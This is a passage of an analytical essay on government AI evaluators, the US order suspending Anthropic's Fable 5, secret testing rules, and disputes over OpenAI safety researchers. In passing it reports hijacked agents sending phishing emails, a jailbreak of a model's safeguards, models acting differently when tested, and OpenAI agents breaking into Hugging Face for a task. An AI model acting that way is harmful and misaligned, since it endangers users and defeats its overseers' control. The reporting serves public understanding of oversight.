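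Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating the risk both if donors release the money and if they don't. Only one estimate can be scored, because only one of those conditions will occur. The estimates can also mislead, as Alexander explains with elections. Voters may remove a government because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of the economy if the opposition wins will be pessimistic even if the opposition would do no harm. Similarly, donors release emergency money when an attack already looks likely, so attacks may be more common when donors pay, even if the money helps.

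A donor wants to know what the money would change, but no one can observe the same events both with and without the donation. Researchers at the institute are therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

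## How governments certify claims about AI risk

Forecasters and evaluation groups can persuade people that an AI model is dangerous, but they can't stop anyone from using it, as a government can. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, then its newest public model, for every customer after the US government acted on what seems to have been a report of a weakness in the model's safeguards.

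Few government findings have such drastic legal consequences, but people rely even on findings that have none. A hospital manager who bans a chatbot because a blogger called it insecure may have to defend the decision, but she probably won't if she can point to a government evaluation. Officials can also see things that other people can't, such as intelligence about hackers and versions of models that companies don't sell.

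### The British, American and European offices

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the other two, enforces a law, the AI Act.

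| | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Research on serious AI risks, above all to security | Testing, standards, and comparing American with foreign AI | Enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models |
| Access | By agreement, or by downloading open models | By agreement, or by downloading open models | Can demand documents and access to models |
| Publication | Chooses what to publish | Chooses what to publish; detailed reports on Chinese models | Must protect the trade secrets it obtains |
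| Power to act | None; it informs ministers | None of its own, but its parent department runs export controls | Can have a model restricted or recalled, and its maker fined |

An agreement can give an institute better material than the public has. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Beijing company's model with American ones. CAISI tested the American models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards switched off, because testers can't tell whether a model that refuses to attack a program would be able to. On one test, which involved turning known flaws in the code behind the Chrome browser into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2 per cent. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and repeat its half of the comparison, but outsiders can't get the American models in the form CAISI used.

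The British institute, AISI, tracks how long freely downloadable models take to match the hacking skills of the best closed ones. In July 2026 it put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese model released in October did about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new "cyber ranges" (practice networks for attacks). Ministers who read this learn roughly when anyone will be able to run such a model without safeguards, but they gain no power to prevent it.

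### What the new names changed

Until 2025 both institutes had "AI Safety Institute" in their names. The British government changed "Safety" to "Security" that February. It announced that the institute would focus on national security and crime, including weapons, cyberattacks and images of child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

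CAISI's new tasks partly concern competition between countries. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a NIST press release from September 2025, CAISI must assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI, the adoption of foreign systems, the state of international competition, and security flaws or "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' products. NIST's news page still lists the old institute's draft guidance to help developers evaluate and reduce risks.

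The two institutes still test whether models can help with hacking, and CAISI still asks them sensitive questions about biology, so the changes affected secondary work more than the main work. AISI also funds alignment research. But if an employer's AI system wrongly rejected older applicants after the renaming, they could not expect the British institute to investigate and would have to turn to an equality or data protection regulator. AISI's findings on hacking are no less accurate as a result, but readers can't treat its silence about bias as evidence that AI systems are unbiased.

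### Testing DeepSeek

A September 2025 press release announced CAISI's evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to test Chinese models. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

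| Subject | What CAISI reported |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best US model led on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks |
| Cost | One US model did similar work for 35 per cent less on average |
| Hijacking | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task |
| Jailbreaking | With a common trick, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for US models |
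| Politics | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January |

The hijacking and jailbreaking results are clearly about security. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords, which would worry a customer in any country. The jailbreaking gap matters to a firm that builds a service on DeepSeek. It is less useful as a measure of what criminals can do, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, as CAISI pointed out in its later report on GLM-5.2. The same is true of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

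Price and popularity have nothing to do with security. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini, which is useful to anyone choosing a supplier or trying to sell American AI abroad.

The political test is harder to classify. A model that repeats a government's falsehoods misleads its users, who may include voters and journalists. But "four times as many" sounds worse than the underlying rates. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives these as 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese for DeepSeek's V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested only for Chinese Communist Party narratives, so repeating another government's propaganda would not affect a model's score. When CAISI ran an expanded version of the test on another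 Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the results varied widely by language. NIST reports that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and promised continued American leadership. His conclusion was much broader than CAISI's tests, which covered three models from one Chinese company. The results don't apply to a French model, or to a Chinese one that resists attacks better. CAISI found such a Chinese model in July 2026, when none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

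That finding is also some evidence that CAISI doesn't simply look for bad news about China. When it evaluated DeepSeek's V4, it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. It found that V4 did worse on some tests than DeepSeek's own report had suggested, but NIST also reported that V4 cost less than other models of similar capability. In mathematics, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 the instructions that its maker recommends; without them, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower. The July report has no section on political speech. Trade policy seems to have affected the answers less than it affected which models CAISI examined, which questions it asked in 2025 and how Lutnick described the answers.

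Some of the comparisons are hard to check, however. In July 2026 the two institutes tested another Chinese model together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for unnamed leading American models. Readers can't reproduce that average without knowing which models it includes.

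### A voluntary scheme and a compulsory order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". In the same period they had to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly did not authorise compulsory licences for new models.

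The length of the access period was a compromise. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

Ten days after the signing, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, presumably because it could not sort customers by nationality.

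The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown officials a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said it had checked the report and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It added that the US government and the British institute had been among the testers of Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

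Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, and it had seen only what it believed was the basis for the order. Officials may have known something worse, but they published nothing, so outsiders had only the company's account. The pre-launch testing was also of little use as a certificate, because no rule stated what a model had to do to pass or what protection it gained by passing.

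The legal basis was secret too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites an official confirming that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely authority as a 2018 law that lets the department privately inform a company that it needs an export licence. Officials had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. J. Benton Heath had earlier argued in Just Security that the president could not lawfully create a compulsory permit scheme without a statute, and that courts would quickly block one. The executive order cited no such statute, but the Commerce Department apparently already had one that it could use against a single company.

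The controls lasted 18 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Lutnick gave the reasons for lifting them on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Fable returned on 1 July.

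All three commitments concern the company's behavior, and none includes a claim that the model is now safe. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers normally use that word about human values rather than national interests. In response, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

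Meanwhile OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. The government didn't need an export order this time, probably because OpenAI had watched the events of the previous two weeks. OpenAI said it didn't want this arrangement to become the norm, in a statement quoted by the risk analysts at RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

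### The rules nobody may read

On 3 August the White House said that its voluntary framework for testing AI models was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the public would not see the final version. The benchmarks and thresholds were classified. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework still had not been published.

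*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September, it narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies joining a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the names of the "trusted partners", and the legal authority for it all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government declined to hand over the key documents, despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month.

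On 30 October the White House refused to release its AI framework records and supplied an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) counts 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". That document was withheld in full under three exemptions, one of which covers classified information. This is odd, because Constantin had written in August that the framework was not classified. Perhaps it was classified later, or only a few passages are classified.

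Governments have good reasons to keep the tests secret. A company that knew the exact hacking tasks could train its model to fail them, and criminals could learn which attacks officials fear most. Those reasons don't justify withholding a list of who gets early access or the name of the law that permits the scheme. Under Article 64 of the old French penal code, everyone in the courtroom knew which question the psychiatrist had to answer, whereas under this scheme the companies may know the question but the public doesn't.

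*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, lists what remained unclear in October, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last of these could determine how much the British institute gets to see, because its access to American models depends on companies' goodwill and, since June, also on what the US government allows.

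### What the EU can do since August 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

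The EU AI Act's rules are public, including the one that decides which models get the closest attention. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This measure is crude because computing power is only loosely related to danger, and a cleverly trained small model could be dangerous yet fall below the threshold. But a company can work out in advance whether its model exceeds the threshold, and critics can argue that it is set in the wrong place, neither of which is possible with the American threshold.

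A company can also challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice. This process is slower because the Commission has to gather information and hear the company's side, so it would be unlikely to remove a model in an afternoon. If the jailbreak of Fable had been as bad as American officials apparently feared, their method would have been better for the first few days. It is much harder to defend for the months afterwards, when they had time to publish reasons.

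The Act also exempts research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market. Companies use some of the most worrying models only internally, so the AI Office may have the least power over the models for which METR found outside evidence hardest to get.

### Writing down what experts agree on

The International AI Safety Report has a different kind of official standing, without legal force. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 30 writers, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, produced the second edition, published in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A full draft then went to senior advisers, an Expert Advisory Panel, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

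Governments and international organisations nominate the panel. The published list names 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. It includes China but not the United States, although most of the leading AI companies are American. Panel members give technical feedback, which the writers use "where appropriate". Governments therefore have less control here than over the summaries of the UN's climate panel, which they approve line by line. Britain has a larger role than the other countries because AISI provides much of the secretariat and the Crown owns the copyright.

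The International AI Safety Report deals with disagreement mainly by describing a range of possibilities. For example, it says that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. This edition also draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD. The report makes no policy recommendations, and it carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any particular contributor, including the chair.

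The disclaimer allows people who disagree deeply to work on one document. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has often warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. The drawback is that readers can't assume all of the more than 100 experts who contributed agree with any given sentence.

The new edition is also narrower than the first, which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on "emerging risks" from the most capable models, partly because a UN panel is examining a wider range of issues. Within about a year, this decision and the British renaming moved two official bodies away from harms such as discrimination. Both bodies had reasons, but a minister who reads only these sources could easily mistake the change in topics for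 evidence that such harms have become less serious.

### Should governments do this at all?

A government can compel companies to disclose evidence that METR has to negotiate for. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November assessment, and METR could only tell its readers that it had done so. The AI Office could demand comparable documents, at least for models sold in Europe. Someone also has to be able to act on a bad result, and most people would rather give that power to officials who answer to voters than to a company's chief executive. Even Anthropic, in its protest against the June order, said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that Trump's executive order contained the basic structure of a workable system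 but mistakenly left it voluntary.

The American system has critics on both the left and the right. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one. The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", and Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

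Their main worry is what officials could ask for in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that when a company needs government approval to earn revenue, the government can extract concessions, including over what a model may output. Conner imagines officials giving only one political party early access to a new model, or holding up a rival of a firm in which the president's family has invested. He does not claim that either has happened. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Because the reasons for the June order are secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether that dispute influenced it, and an honest official cannot show that it didn't.

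The older fear about regulators is that industry will capture them, and there is some evidence of that here. Three companies saw a draft of rules that remain hidden from everyone else. NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and AI companies help fund the British institute's Alignment Project. But a government controlled by the industry would probably not have shut down a leading company's best model. Companies may have more influence over routine matters, such as how long a review lasts, than over decisions that frightened officials make in a hurry.

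Government tests have the same weaknesses as other tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. Government certification doesn't fix this, and could make it worse if buyers stop asking questions once they see it.

One remedy for national bias is to have several governments test the same model. AISI and CAISI did so with Kimi K3, but they are close partners, and both were examining a Chinese product. The results would be more convincing if British, American and Chinese scientists tested one American and one Chinese model together and reported the same scores. That is unlikely to happen soon, since for part of June American officials tried to deny all foreigners access to Fable.

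## AI safety researchers as specific intellectuals

Governments, companies and forecasting panels consult experts on AI risk, but there is no agreed way to identify them. The field has no equivalent of the exams and licence that qualify a heart surgeon, and an expert may be a professor of machine learning, a philosopher, or an employee of the company that built the model in question. In 2015 the funder Holden Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and people still disagree about who does.

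### A vocabulary test for experts

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey meant to explain why people who build AI disagree so much about its dangers. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Few were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey.

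Participants rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The safety terms included "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, and "scalable oversight", research on supervising superhuman AI. Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Then they read a short text about AI and rated the statements again.

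Field counted people as unfamiliar with a term if they had never heard of it or had only heard of it. By that measure, 63 per cent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence and 58 per cent with scalable oversight. Field writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. People who knew the terms less well tended to worry less. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. He compares AI experts to software developers, who don't automatically know about cybersecurity.

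A critic could reply that if a field tests expertise by its own vocabulary, its critics will always fail. Most astronomers would do badly on a test of astrological terms, but nobody would conclude that they doubt astrology because they haven't read enough of it. However, people who can't explain herd immunity may well underrate vaccines for that reason. Ignorance of the terms goes with scepticism in both cases, so the pattern alone can't show whether AI safety is more like astrology or immunology.

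Several of Field's results favour the critic:

- The link is weak. Knowing "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief.
- Only about 25 people knew "scalable oversight" well or fairly well, so the 15 per cent is roughly four people. The 25 probably include most of the safety researchers, who learned the term because they were already worried.
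- The readings had no significant effect on anyone's views, although a text that takes five minutes is a feeble cure for ignorance.
- At least a fifth of participants must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77 per cent did) and that people generally overstate those risks (43 per cent did). That is a coherent opinion, and it doesn't sound like ignorance.

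A sceptic could use the same survey to argue the reverse, that fear of AI comes from not knowing how it works, because the most worried participants knew slightly less about machine learning. That argument would be just as weak, since the averages Field gives for safety researchers are consistent with a group of only seven people. About four in ten of all participants were also unfamiliar with "Markov random fields", a standard topic in machine learning courses, yet no one doubted that they were experts.

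Field is more convincing in saying that skill at building AI isn't the same as knowledge of its dangers. But finding out whether a sceptic is wrong requires looking at the objection. One participant complained after the reading that the writer had naively extended a line on a graph, which is a disagreement about evidence. Another wrote that language models are "non-agential", with no objectives of their own. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) recounts. The break-in counts against the objection, and would do so even if the term "instrumental convergence" didn't exist.

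### Pay, access and a say in the evidence

Foucault located an intellectual by class, by conditions of work and by the politics of truth in his society. All three apply to safety researchers at AI companies, though their class position is unusual because many of them own part of the business. Companies pay staff partly in shares that "vest", or become theirs, after a set period. CTech reports that OpenAI is preparing for a possible public offering at a value of around $1 trillion, so even a tiny holding could be worth a lot.

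Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that both companies were gambling with people's lives. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes him defending his credibility by saying that he had left before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) treats such endorsements from current staff as the new element, since people had resigned with similar warnings before.

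Owning shares doesn't stop people from talking about extinction. It could have more influence on small judgements that outsiders don't see, such as whether a model is good enough to replace a junior colleague, a question Anthropic asked 16 of its employees in early 2026.

As for conditions of work, a safety researcher needs unreleased models, internal records and a great deal of computing power, which only the employer can supply, whereas a historian who falls out with her university can still visit the archives. The employer may also take an interest in what its researchers publish under their own names. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he showed his post about the move to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, although he was speaking only for himself. He discloses this at the top of the post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy,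 going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), and the reviews may not have changed its wording.

These researchers are most unusual in that they help decide what counts as evidence of safety. A French court psychiatrist answers a question that lawmakers wrote, while researchers at OpenAI helped write the questions themselves. One of them co-wrote the company's safety strategy, and another co-led its work on safety cases. By Foucault's reasoning, a dispute at work over such standards can matter to everyone. If researchers persuade their company not to release models whose reasoning people can't follow, the decision affects millions of users who will never hear about it.

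However, the employer decides who has this say and can change its mind. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes the preparedness team as the third safety team OpenAI has dissolved, after its "superalignment" and "AGI readiness" teams. Members of a dissolved team may continue the same work elsewhere in the company, but they can no longer give a verdict as a team.

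### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Wang had done the work on strategy and safety cases just mentioned. Korbak had also been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni worked on too. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable", which mostly means that people can catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

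In its first statement, which Forlini (2026) quotes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and had broken the trust its work depends on. On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

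OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the three broke policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI also said it was still committed to outside evaluators, and shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The company has not said publicly what the information was or who received it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentions reports that some of it may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

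The three researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they leaked a story to The Information about models that are harder to monitor, and say that the story undermined their own work. They also deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. In the letter and in posts on X, each described a different case:

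- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
- Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and understood that senior people supported the work.
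- Wang said that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had let her into the inbox for recruiting, and she says that IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

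### Who may tell an evaluator what

The two sides hardly disagree about outside evaluation in general. The letter recommends that OpenAI keep its promise of "employee-like" access for evaluators, preserve monitorability, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety groups, and OpenAI says it agrees. The dispute, at least over Korbak and Balesni, is about whether the company, through its procedures, or a researcher in daily contact with an evaluator decides what the evaluator hears. Wang's case is different because it concerns an executive's inbox, which has nothing to do with evaluators.

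A company has good reasons to keep that decision for itself. Employees who follow their own judgement will sooner or later give away a trade secret, a customer's data or a technique that hackers could use. METR also works on terms that let companies remove information before publication, which is hard to maintain if evaluators have already received the material informally. A company that can't predict what its staff will pass on may decide to admit fewer evaluators.

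However, an evaluator who hears only what a company has approved will have trouble knowing what to ask for. METR's staff could not request a log they didn't know existed. Someone who knows the systems has to tell them where to look, and because this kind of investigation is new, that person will constantly face questions that no policy covers. If he can lose his job for a wrong guess, he will probably say less, and METR will learn less even if its formal access stays the same.

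The descriptions of OpenAI's policies as "clear" and as written while the investigation went along could both be accurate. OpenAI may have had a clear general rule about confidential information but no clear rule about how it applied to METR, an outside group it had invited in. In that case, whether Korbak broke the rule would depend on messages that neither side has published. OpenAI may be withholding details for legal reasons or to protect the people involved, but as a result outsiders can't check its account. Even Oppenheimer, whose hearing was unfair in other ways, received written charges. The researchers' account comes from people who naturally want to clear their names, and METR, which knows what Korbak told it, declined to comment.

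OpenAI's reasons also don't change what its agents did in July. In late August, METR had published its report on the break-in. The report's accuracy depends on its evidence, not on whether one of METR's contacts said more than he should have.

The letter's most practical request is that OpenAI write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help whichever account is true. If the rules had been as clear as OpenAI says, the company would lose very little by publishing them.

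### A thousand signatures

According to the letter, Wang coined "pacing" to mean deliberately managing the speed of AI development, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made the term popular. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures from AI company employees on the first day, 28 July, and the total later reached 1,171. Wang and her colleagues counted 394 from OpenAI.

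*Pacing the Frontier* argues that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that automation might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to back an international effort to develop technical tools and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. As Stan points out, it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

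In the first step of that argument, the signatories speak from their professional positions. An outsider can't easily tell how close a company is to automating its own research, so it matters that the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The page gives job titles for many of the leading signatories. But the statement includes no data, so readers have to accept the claim on the basis of the signatories' status.

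The conclusion that society may need the option of buying time is made on behalf of everybody. Some of the attached comments go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". According to the site, all comments are made in a personal capacity, which puts the signatories in much the same position as Durkheim in the Dreyfus affair, who said that he and his colleagues had acted more as men than as specialists. But there would be no reason to print the job titles if they were irrelevant. Foucault's atomic scientists also used knowledge from a particular post to speak about a danger to everyone, and Foucault saw nothing wrong with that.

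Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, so their employees took little risk by signing. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of independent judgement than they would have been if the companies had objected. The letter also contains no demands on the companies themselves. Its defenders can answer that this follows from its argument, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. That risk is a real obstacle to slowing down but a weaker excuse for secrecy, since a company could publish better evidence of how close it is to automated research without stopping any work.

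### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October, the day the dismissed researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio asked their former colleagues to quit. Bengio helped develop deep learning, the method today's AI systems depend on, and chairs the International AI Safety Report. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) is addressed to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work.

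He grants that insiders have real reasons to stay, above all their access to "vastly more information and resources than the public". But he argues that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. He doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He also offers himself as a warning, since he spent years playing down such risks so he could keep doing work he loved.

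Bengio often sounds like a universal intellectual. He writes of a threat to "the fabric of human experience itself". Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he had called for action on behalf of more than any personal, commercial or national interest. But people listen to him on AI because of what he knows about machine learning, so he borrows less from other people's science than Zola did. His claim that "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable" isn't a scientific finding, and taken literally it would rule out nearly all advanced AI research, including his own.

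He has a post as well, at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it lacks "time, and people like you". He is therefore trying to recruit from the same group of researchers he is telling to leave their employers. This doesn't make his argument wrong, but a researcher weighing it should take that interest into account.

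### What a researcher loses by leaving

How much a researcher loses by leaving an AI company depends on what they want to say. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views after he had given up his access, and its authority came from the three years before he left. He can still describe how the two companies made decisions while he was there, and that knowledge goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of models. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every few months, as METR has measured, what a former employee knows about the best internal model will be badly out of date within a year. A person can argue that companies shouldn't gamble with other people's lives without working at an AI company.

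Someone who loses a post doesn't necessarily lose the status of an expert, either. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a safety researcher there, over an alleged leak, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Field later included a text by Aschenbrenner among the arguments about AI risk that he gave his participants.

Bengio's appeal has another drawback, which he doesn't discuss. The most worried staff are the most likely to follow it, and their departure would change what companies hear from those who remain. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, half of whom think a new model is dangerous, and 30 of the worried half resign. In a survey of the remaining 70, only 29 per cent would say the model is dangerous, though the model hasn't changed. If a company relies on staff surveys to judge whether a model has reached a threshold,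 resignations could make its next risk report more reassuring.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 but stayed close to the evidence by joining METR, which he saw as a way to check on the companies from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that some of the people he knows at AI companies feel trapped, because if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. He is also pessimistic about political support for slowing AI down while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". At METR he will probably see less of Anthropic's work than before and more of its competitors'. He will also depend on people who stayed at the companies, since someone inside each one has to explain its systems to METR, as Korbak did at OpenAI.
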